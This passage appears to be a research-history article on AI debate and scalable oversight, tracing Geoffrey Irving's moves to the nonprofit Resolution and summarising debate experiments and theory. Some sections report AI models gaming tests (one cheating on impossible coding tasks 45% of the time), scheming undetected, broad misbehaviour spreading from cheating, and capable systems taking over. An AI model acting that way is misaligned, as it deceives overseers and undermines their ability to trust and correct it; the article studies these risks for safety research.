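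The name lasted two weeks. Irving explained in *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform* that a friend had just given the same name to a startup that checks software mathematically. The nonprofit renamed itself Resolution, partly after an algorithm for proving theorems.

The founders initially hoped to raise between $100 million and $150 million. In July, Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* reported that they had raised slightly more. Coefficient Giving, the charitable funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, promised $108 million outright. The other $52 million depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing it needs. Coefficient Giving confirmed the grant only six weeks after the first conversation.

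This was the funder's largest AI safety grant ever, according to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). In 2024, Coefficient Giving committed $168 million in total to technical AI safety, security and training people for the field. Even without the conditional part, Resolution's grant was about three times the size of AISI's Alignment Project, which funded 60 projects. Resolution had no other funder at the start but planned to find more once it had results.

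### Debate becomes one bet among several

Resolution wants 40 to 80 staff within two years, many of them in Berkeley, California. Its founders don't think any single approach is very likely to succeed, so they plan to pursue several at once. Each area will have a director with a lot of control over hiring and research, and Irving will oversee the directors.

Debate belongs to scalable oversight, alongside amplification and Bengio's work on AI systems that propose and test hypotheses. The other areas Irving listed for 80,000 Hours were complexity theory, learning theory, personas, agent foundations and philosophy. Learning theory studies how training changes what a network learns, and agent foundations studies idealised reasoners, including ones that reason about themselves.

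Personas are groups of traits that tend to appear together in a model. In one well-known experiment, researchers trained a model to write code with security holes, and it also began to praise dictators. Irving finds this partly encouraging, because good traits might spread the same way. The racist poems at DeepMind had made him doubt that good behaviour carries over to new tasks, but a theory of personas might predict when it does.

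When asked which technique he would bet on, Irving named a combination of scalable oversight, personas and learning theory, but he still likes the basic idea of debate. He illustrated it with Robert Moses, a New York official who drafted state laws containing clauses that gave him power. Legislators noticed the clauses only after they had passed the bills. Irving said that a second Moses on the other side could have warned them in time. Debate gives Bob this job, with the usual problem that the second Moses may not find the clause either.

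### A safe outcome that training can't reach

Much of the theory of debate concerns equilibria, which are pairs of strategies where neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. The founders point out that proving honesty is an equilibrium is useless if practical training never reaches that equilibrium.

Rock-paper-scissors shows how that can happen. At the equilibrium, both players choose at random, playing each move a third of the time. But suppose each player learns by switching to whatever would have beaten the other's last move. If Alice plays rock, Bob switches to paper, so Alice switches to scissors, and Bob switches to rock. They will cycle through the moves forever. The 2018 debate paper warned that debaters might cycle between honesty and lying in a similar way.

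Training can also converge on a bad strategy. Irving told 80,000 Hours that some versions of AlphaGo seemed superhuman when they played themselves and earlier versions, but then lost badly to a person. DeepMind changed something and retrained the program. Developers could find the problem because a strong human player could test the program. If two models learn to debate questions that nobody can answer, they might converge on equally bad strategies without anyone noticing.

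Experiments with current models may not reveal much about this. Irving says models can argue for only a couple of turns before their accuracy drops sharply, whereas people can debate for hours. This may be one reason extra rounds made so little difference in DeepMind's 2024 experiments.

Resolution hopes learning theory will help. Timaeus's research might show which periods of training matter most, and scalable oversight could then supply good judgments during those periods. The founders also want to prove that, with enough training and data, the chance of unsafe behaviour falls to an acceptable level. They intend to prove this for simplified learners, not real neural networks, and the researchers would then try to bring real training closer to the conditions in the theorems.

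Irving also suggested training a small model many times with slight changes and saving perhaps 1,000 copies along the way. The copies would map where training branches towards good or bad behaviour, and researchers could test different methods on that map. This work addresses one of the largest gaps in the debate safety case, but an answer for a small model would still leave developers unsure about a much larger one.

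### Why the founders want to automate theory

AISI's alignment team had tried to bring more people into the field. Irving said Resolution would still hire researchers but would rely more on machines. He thinks superintelligence could arrive within two or three years, which is very little time to develop a new mathematical theory by hand.

His case for automating theory starts with how developers train models. A model improves fastest on tasks where software can check the result, because it can make many attempts and earn reward for the successful ones. If a model writes a formal-language proof that a debate protocol works, a program can check every line. With an experiment, somebody still has to decide whether it tested the right thing.

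The founders also want to use theory and experiments to check each other. Suppose one bad idea in ten gets past the theory, and one in ten gets past the experiments. Only one in a hundred gets past both if the two checks fail independently, but the second check adds nothing if both miss the same ideas.

The advantage of proofs is limited. Resolution expects its models to begin with informal mathematics, which somebody has to read. The founders also acknowledge that choosing definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and that a proof about a toy version of the problem can't give full confidence about a real system. A proof checker would probably have caught the mistake in the first version of the prover-estimator paper, but it could not have shown whether people can find stable arguments for the questions that matter.

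Irving hopes that people will spend more time on those definitions while the machines look for proofs and counterexamples. He thinks the work could be quick if the mathematics is fairly shallow. If it takes decades of deep theory, faster proofs may not help enough.

### Ten papers with the same flaw

Just before they left AISI, Irving and Pfau helped write *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, May 2026). The paper considers a plan in which each generation of AI agents does the research needed to make the next one safe. The plan was modelled partly on Leike's at OpenAI, and Leike commented on the paper. The paper argues that even if the agents don't deliberately sabotage the work, the plan could lead people to trust a dangerous system.

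The final step in each generation is to estimate how likely the next system is to be secretly pursuing its own goals. Because researchers can't test this by giving the system a chance to cause a disaster, they have to rely on indirect evidence, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models, and decide how much weight to give it. Experts can disagree about this even after reading all the results.

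Training on reviewers' approval makes the problem worse, because the errors that remain will tend to be the ones reviewers miss. Agents may also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would show the model that it's in a test. Reviewers would have to find such errors among far more research than people could produce.

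Even correct papers can add up to a wrong conclusion. Bowkis and colleagues imagined ten papers that all seem to show that a system is safe but rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave. Suppose a reader starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the system is scheming, and each paper cuts the odds to a third. If the papers are independent, the chance falls to

$$\frac{1}{1 + 3^{10}} \approx \frac{1}{59{,}000}$$

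Suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong and the papers show nothing. The reader should still think there is about a 5% chance of scheming, half of that 10%. Ten more papers based on the same theory would barely change this estimate. Human researchers share assumptions too, but copies of one model also share their training and many of their blind spots.

Scalable oversight is supposed to help with judgments like these, but the paper argues that debate and recursive reward modeling may not be enough. Splitting the assessment into smaller questions still leaves some that experts disagree about, such as how far the results of an experiment on one model apply to another. Combining the answers is harder. The original debate method assumes that a conclusion follows if each part is true, but a safety assessment has to combine probabilities, and several of the estimates may be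 wrong for the same reason.

Prover-estimator debate partly achieves this, because Bob can say how the claims are connected. But with ten papers in one round, the proof's estimate of his work would grow roughly a billionfold. He would also need to recognise that the papers share a weakness.

The paper is an argument and doesn't measure how often automated research would fail in this way. Some of its evidence comes from current models, such as Claude Opus 4.7, which tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time on impossible coding tasks. Such cheating is fairly easy to catch, but the authors are worried about errors that are harder to catch. They suggest a test in which one team hides errors in a collection of papers and another team uses AI agents to find them.

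Irving gave 80,000 Hours another reason why automation might help capabilities more than alignment. Suppose developers choose a bad oversight method for one generation of models in five. If the result is a weak model, they will notice and try again. If the result is a capable model that takes over, they won't get another chance. Over five generations, the chance of at least one such failure would be

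$$1 - 0.8^5 \approx 67\%$$

In its launch post, Resolution cites the warning and admits that automation may not work in time. It plans to have models from different developers check each other's work, which should help when their mistakes differ. It also hopes that researchers from several areas, working in one organisation, will notice obstacles that a single team would miss.

### Company, government or nonprofit

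Resolution's founders considered joining an AI company, where they would have had better access to models and could have seen how the company trained them. They stayed independent partly so they could speak openly if they found that alignment was too hard. They also believed that company safety work had narrowed to too few approaches, most of them based only on experiments. Even if a company promised to let them work on something else, they expected more urgent projects to pull them away.

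Irving went further, telling 80,000 Hours that many safety researchers should leave companies for governments or nonprofits. Companies already employ a lot of them, so one more adds less there than in a government with very few. He also thought that a company would partly make up for the loss of one person's work. He agreed that it would probably be bad if everyone left.

This argument is most convincing for researchers whose colleagues do similar work. It fits less well with the founders' complaint that companies neglect unusual ideas, because a researcher with an unusual idea is the hardest to replace. Brown-Cohen, for example, was still publishing debate theory from Google DeepMind in 2026. Irving's own description of the companies gives little reason to expect that someone else would take up this work if Brown-Cohen left.

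Coefficient Giving also thinks many people at AI companies could do more good by starting their own projects, and it launched a programme to fund them. It is not a neutral judge, because it funds Resolution, but its money weakens the financial argument for staying at a company. Resolution says it pays well above what nonprofits and universities usually offer, though it can't match the shares that companies give their staff.

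The main argument for doing this research at a company is access, and even Irving accepts it for work that needs full-scale reinforcement learning. Resolution has money for small and medium-sized experiments but won't do large training runs, so it would need a company's help to find out whether honest debate depends on the scale of training.

Companies also decide which methods to use. The founders acknowledge that no nonprofit working on alignment theory has yet changed how developers train frontier models. Irving hopes to show companies which methods fail and encourage them to try better ones on their own systems. Someone at the company has to understand the result and persuade colleagues to use it, which Shah had described as the harder part of safety work at Google DeepMind.

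Independent researchers can do some of the same experiments without inside access. Irving said that AISI had used models anyone can download to get a result similar to Anthropic's, in which learning to cheat led to other misbehaviour. Downloadable models are less useful for studying behaviour that appears only in the most capable systems, which companies may keep to themselves for some time.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in *Import AI 461* that the industry was handling the failures of current models more or less well because it had learned to watch for them and work on them. But he wanted better methods before AI systems start building their successors. He also welcomed Resolution's independence, because the organization could raise the alarm if a company did something dangerous.

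Glaese made a similar point for OpenAI when it gave money to AISI's fund. She said the field needed "independent teams testing different assumptions and approaches", according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology. A company risks little by saying this, and neither she nor Clark said that their own researchers should leave. Still, both accept that some of the work should happen elsewhere, so the disagreement is mainly about how many people should do it there.

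Governments would matter even if nonprofits found a good method. Irving thinks a safe training method might be two to ten times slower than an unsafe one. A company in a close race would be reluctant to use it, and Resolution can't make the company's rivals slow down too. So he kept recommending government jobs after leaving his own.

### AISI after the departures

AISI lost at least five people to Resolution: Irving, Pfau, Holness-Tofts and at least two others from the alignment team. It is unclear who now leads AISI's alignment work. Benjamin Hilton had been head of alignment, but by February 2026 he was also hiring for a new team on the risks from AI agents, with Irving as its adviser, according to an AISI job advert. The leadership may therefore have begun to change before Resolution existed.

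In June the AI Security Institute still listed Irving as its chief scientist, and Adam Beaumont was its interim director. Henry de Zoete became the permanent director in August, and UKTN reported that Nate Burnikell was joining as chief strategy officer at the same time. De Zoete and Burnikell were experienced policy advisers, so neither appointment replaced the technical leadership Irving had provided. It is unclear whether anyone else has taken his post.

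AISI continued its alignment research. In June it was recruiting for a team on model transparency, and in August it was still offering its alignment team's help to the researchers it had funded. It also worked with Resolution on the 2026 study of human and AI judges.

The departures may be one reason the Alignment Project's second round didn't open as planned. In March 2026, the AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* still told researchers to expect applications to reopen that summer. Several members of the team that ran the fund then left. But the first round may also have used up the money, and the change of director may have contributed.

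Resolution may replace a little of that funding, since it has set aside a small part of its grant for good alignment research elsewhere. It doesn't plan to hire people who still need a lot of mentoring, and its founders acknowledge that recruiting experienced researchers may leave fewer people to train new ones.

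## How much did the moves explain?

The moves better explain where researchers wrote debate theory than when anyone tested debate on language models. Most of the theory came from wherever Irving was working, but groups he never joined ran two of the most informative experiments. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) mainly studied debates between people, and *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) studied debates between language models.

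### Where the debate papers came from

The table lists these two experiments and the works on debate that matter most to this history. Each one proposes or analyses a way of running debates, or reports on debates that took place. The list is hand-picked and leans towards the organisations where Irving and Leike worked, so it can't show what share of all debate research each organisation produced. It omits, for example, *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, a theoretical paper from 2019 by people who took no part in these moves, and the 2026 paper on debate training and reward hacking.

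| Year | Work | Where the authors worked | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | *AI safety via debate* | OpenAI | Theory; model experiment |
| 2019 | *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* | OpenAI | Plan for human experiments |
| 2019–2020 | Barnes and colleagues' physics debates | OpenAI | Human experiment; theory |
| 2020 | *Debate update* | OpenAI | Human experiment; theory |
| 2023 | Michael and colleagues | New York University, Cohere, Anthropic | Human experiment; model experiment |
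| 2023 | Radhakrishnan's progress update | Anthropic | Model experiment |
| 2023 | *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* | Google DeepMind | Theory |
| 2024 | Khan and colleagues | University College London, Anthropic and four others | Model experiment, with human and model judges |
| 2024 | Kenton and colleagues | Google DeepMind | Model experiment |
| 2025 | The debate safety case | AISI | Theory |
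| 2025 | *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* | AISI, Google DeepMind; two universities from 2026 | Theory |
| 2026 | *Debate is efficient with your time* | Google DeepMind, AISI | Theory |
| 2026 | *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* | Google DeepMind, American universities | Theory |

Researchers at OpenAI wrote the theory up to 2020, and researchers at DeepMind wrote it in 2023. Since 2025 it has come mostly from AISI and DeepMind. Irving worked at the three organisations in the same order, which is the best evidence that the research followed him.

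But Brown-Cohen's involvement could explain the recent theoretical work as well as Irving's. Each co-wrote four of the five theoretical works since 2023, and Brown-Cohen was at DeepMind for all four of his. Some of the continuity therefore comes from their partnership, which continued after Irving moved. At OpenAI, Christiano was involved more consistently than Irving. He contributed to all three theoretical works, including the one that came out after Irving left.

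Several moves had no such effect. Irving published no more debate theory for about four years after he went to DeepMind in 2019. Christiano left OpenAI to found ARC and has no later entry in the table. Barnes, the first in the group to run into obfuscated arguments, went on to lead METR. If ideas simply travelled with people, ARC and METR should have become centres of debate research, but neither did.

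Priorities also changed when nobody moved. Leike's team started working on weak-to-strong generalization while he was still at OpenAI, and DeepMind made debate central to its 2025 safety plan more than a year after Irving left.

### Debate in New York and London

The New York University work began with two papers in 2022. Parrish and colleagues, including Samuel Bowman, found that debates of one or two turns didn't help people answer hard reading questions. Michael and colleagues, again including Bowman, then let the debates run longer.

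Their questions were about science fiction stories that the judge hadn't read. Two debaters who had read the story argued for different answers and could show the judge short verbatim quotes from it. Twelve of the 19 participants were undergraduates on the university's debate team. For comparison, the researchers also ran consultancies, in which one person argued unopposed.

After each round, the judge gave a probability for each answer and decided whether to continue. The judge's score was

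$$S = \log_2(p) - 0.05\,t$$

where p is the final probability for the right answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who continues twice and ends at 80% scores about −0.42, while one who says 50-50 and stops immediately scores −1. The small charge for each round discouraged judges from carrying on until the debaters had revealed most of the story.

Judges were right in 84% of the 154 human debates and 74% of the 96 human consultancies, a difference that was only just statistically significant. The researchers added the consultancies partway through the project, so the two conditions weren't perfectly matched. On average, the debaters revealed only 3.5% of the story. The average judge in a consultancy scored −1.24, worse than an immediate 50-50 guess.

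When GPT-4 argued, debate's advantage over consultancy disappeared. Judges were right 78% of the time in debates and 80% in consultancies. GPT-4 gave them little evidence, and over a third of what it quoted in debates was text it had already quoted. It was also bad at defending wrong answers, which made the consultancies easier to judge.

Three months later, Khan and colleagues found a clear benefit from debates between models on questions from the same collection. Copies of GPT-4 Turbo debated for three rounds. For each argument, the model wrote 16 drafts, and a second copy picked the one that seemed most likely to persuade a judge. Software marked which quotes came from the story.

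| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Judges became more accurate as debaters grew more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants did. That supports the 2018 claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, at least when a quote can settle the matter. DeepMind found a much weaker effect when it chose the most persuasive of four drafts. Khan and colleagues also found that letting human judges ask questions made no difference to their accuracy, although Irving had concluded from OpenAI's early debates that a silent judge was a mistake.

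The judges in both studies lacked information, as in DeepMind's tests with a hidden article, while the engineer with the 20,000-line program lacks time and skill.

Irving may have had some indirect influence on this work. Akbir Khan thanks Barnes and McAleese in the 2024 paper's acknowledgements for formative discussions over many years. Irving had hired Barnes at OpenAI and worked with McAleese at DeepMind. But neither of them had to join Khan's university to have those discussions, and anyone could read the 2018 paper. Bowman's work on both experiments explains this line of research at least as well as Irving's influence does.

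### Better models, ChatGPT and computing budgets

The arrival of capable language models explains the timing of these experiments better than any move does. In 2018, OpenAI's debaters were search programs that revealed pixels of an image. In a 2019 experiment by Perez and colleagues, models could pick out passages from a text but couldn't write arguments. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and by July 2024 researchers in New York and London and at Anthropic and DeepMind had published results from debates between language models. During that period Irving left DeepMind, and Leike joined Anthropic only after its debate research had begun.

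Better models also made some researchers less worried. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that some now expect models to absorb human values from the text they train on. David Dalrymple, of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit his AI safety job because he saw no point in doing more speculative alignment work. People who come to think this way have less reason to work on debate, regardless of who they work with.

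Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, told Transformer that basic scalable oversight methods had worked better than he expected, but that less work had gone into developing them than he had hoped. Employing well-known oversight researchers evidently didn't guarantee that companies would put that work in.

The moves of Irving, Christiano and Brown-Cohen mattered more for the theory of debate than for the experiments. A proof about debate doesn't need a language model, but it does need someone who cares enough about the question to work on it, and very few people in this history did.

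Commercial pressure is another possible explanation. ChatGPT's success after November 2022 gave companies a strong reason to put researchers on products, and Leike's complaint about "shiny products" suggests that this happened at OpenAI. But the timing doesn't fit the history of debate research very well. Irving had stopped publishing debate theory years before ChatGPT's release and returned to it a year afterwards. OpenAI announced the Superalignment team and promised it computing power between those two events, in summer 2023. A proper test would compare each company's budgets and staffing before and after ChatGPT, but companies rarely publish those figures in enough detail.

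Computing budgets may explain the kind of work people did. Irving had large models at DeepMind and spent most of his time training them. He went back to proofs at AISI, where he had no frontier models to train, and he later admitted in *Reflections on AISI* that he had overrated work that needs a company's resources. The 2023 theory paper is an exception, because it came from DeepMind and needed hardly any computing.

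By then, outsiders could also do more without a large budget of their own. Khan and colleagues thanked OpenAI and Anthropic for giving them access to models through programmes for outside researchers. Their human judges spent over a thousand hours on the debates, so human labour may have limited the work more than computing power did. But these experiments used existing models, and training models to debate until they stop improving would cost far more.

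### Joining people who already agree

If people choose employers who share their views, they may seem to have brought in priorities that the organisation had before they joined. This is a good explanation for Leike's moves. He praised OpenAI's work on reward modeling when he joined, and Anthropic was studying scalable oversight before he arrived.

Leike's views are also close to those of Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Transformer quotes Amodei saying that models inherit many humanlike motivations from their training on text, and Leike saying that developers can improve their safeguards step by step as models improve. But he doesn't think the hard part is over, and describes current alignment work as "on easy mode" because the models aren't really superhuman yet.

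Irving and Amodei have disagreed since 2018 or 2019, when both were at OpenAI, about whether models will keep behaving well once they surpass human ability. In 2026 Irving told 80,000 Hours that he is still much less reassured by current models than people at the companies are. He has held this view at three organisations since leaving OpenAI, so he can't have picked it up from any of them.

He suggested that moves may shift the balance of opinion at each organization about whether good behaviour will generalize, through an "evaporative cooling" effect. When a liquid evaporates, the fastest molecules escape and the rest is cooler on average. Suppose a company has ten safety researchers and four of them doubt that good behaviour will generalize. If two of the doubters leave, the share of doubters falls from 40% to 25%, although nobody has changed their mind. If those two join a nonprofit with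 four researchers, two of whom are doubters, the share there rises from 50% to 67%. An outsider might think the newcomers had persuaded their colleagues.

Irving mentioned this idea only in passing, and his own career is a mixed example. He left OpenAI for another company, and Amodei left OpenAI about a year later. AISI wasn't working on debate when Irving arrived, so a shared interest in debate can't have attracted him there. Resolution fits the idea much better, because its founders built it around a shared belief that company safety work had become too narrow.

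Companies with many former colleagues in common can also end up with different methods. Amodei and Leike both came to Anthropic from OpenAI, but Irving said that Anthropic tries to give its models good character and explains its reasons to them, with only a few hard rules, whereas OpenAI uses many more rules and puts more emphasis on deferring to people. Anthropic's choice may partly reflect Amodei's old view, since teaching good character makes most sense if it will carry over to new situations, though Irving didn't draw that connection.

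### What happens to an idea when its author moves

Economists have a better way to separate these explanations, but they have applied it to life scientists. In *The Diffusion of Scientific Knowledge across Time and Space*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Sampat (2012) followed 9,483 leading life scientists at American institutions, of whom 2,894 moved to another institution at least 50 miles away between 1975 and 2004.

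The economists concentrated on papers that the scientists had published before they moved, because moving couldn't change what was in them. They paired each paper with one by a scientist who stayed put. Both papers came from the same journal and year, had a similar number of authors, and had followed a similar pattern of citations until the move. The effect of moving is then

$$\text{effect} = (\text{mover}_{\text{after}} - \text{mover}_{\text{before}}) - (\text{stayer}_{\text{after}} - \text{stayer}_{\text{before}})$$

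where each term is the number of citations a year from one area. Suppose scientists near the new institution cited the mover's paper once a year before the move and three times a year afterwards. If citations to the stayer's paper rose from one to two over the same period, the move gets credit for one extra citation a year.

Across 10,249 pairs, scientists near the old institution kept citing the mover's papers about as often as before. Near the new institution, citations rose by 0.069 per paper per year, or roughly one extra citation per paper every 14 or 15 years. This increase is small, but the papers had started with very few citations there. By the end of the study, they had more than twice as many as the stayers' papers had in a randomly chosen area.

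The increase began two years before the move. Azoulay and colleagues took this as strong evidence that institutions recruit scientists partly for ideas the institutions already like. The increase became steeper after the move, so the move probably mattered too.

Debate followed a similar pattern in some ways, since OpenAI and DeepMind both kept working on it after Irving left and AISI took it up after he arrived. The results for patents were less encouraging. Inventors near the old institution cited the mover's patents less, and the decline was still going on ten years later. Companies made about 83% of patent-to-patent citations before the moves, so they may forget a departed researcher's work faster than universities do. OpenAI seems to have lost interest in debate, which would fit this explanation, but DeepMind has stayed interested. The decline in patent citations also seems to have begun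 almost four years before the move, so the departure may not have caused it.

Azoulay and colleagues left out scientists who moved into industry or abroad, so their study doesn't cover moves like Irving's and Leike's. Citations are also an imperfect measure of priorities, since DeepMind's researchers cited recursive reward modeling for years without publishing any attempt to use it.

The history of scalable oversight has no matched pairs. A similar test would need an organisation much like AISI that tried to hire Irving in 2024 and failed. Researchers could then check whether it took up debate anyway. The moves involved only about ten main people, and most of what is known about their reasons comes from their own posts and interviews. Irving gave one of his fullest accounts in 2026, at least seven years after some of the events and while he was recruiting for Resolution.

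So few people were involved that one person's decision could have changed the pattern. If Brown-Cohen had gone to AISI with Irving, almost all the later theory in the table would have come from AISI, and debate theory would have appeared to leave DeepMind when Irving did.
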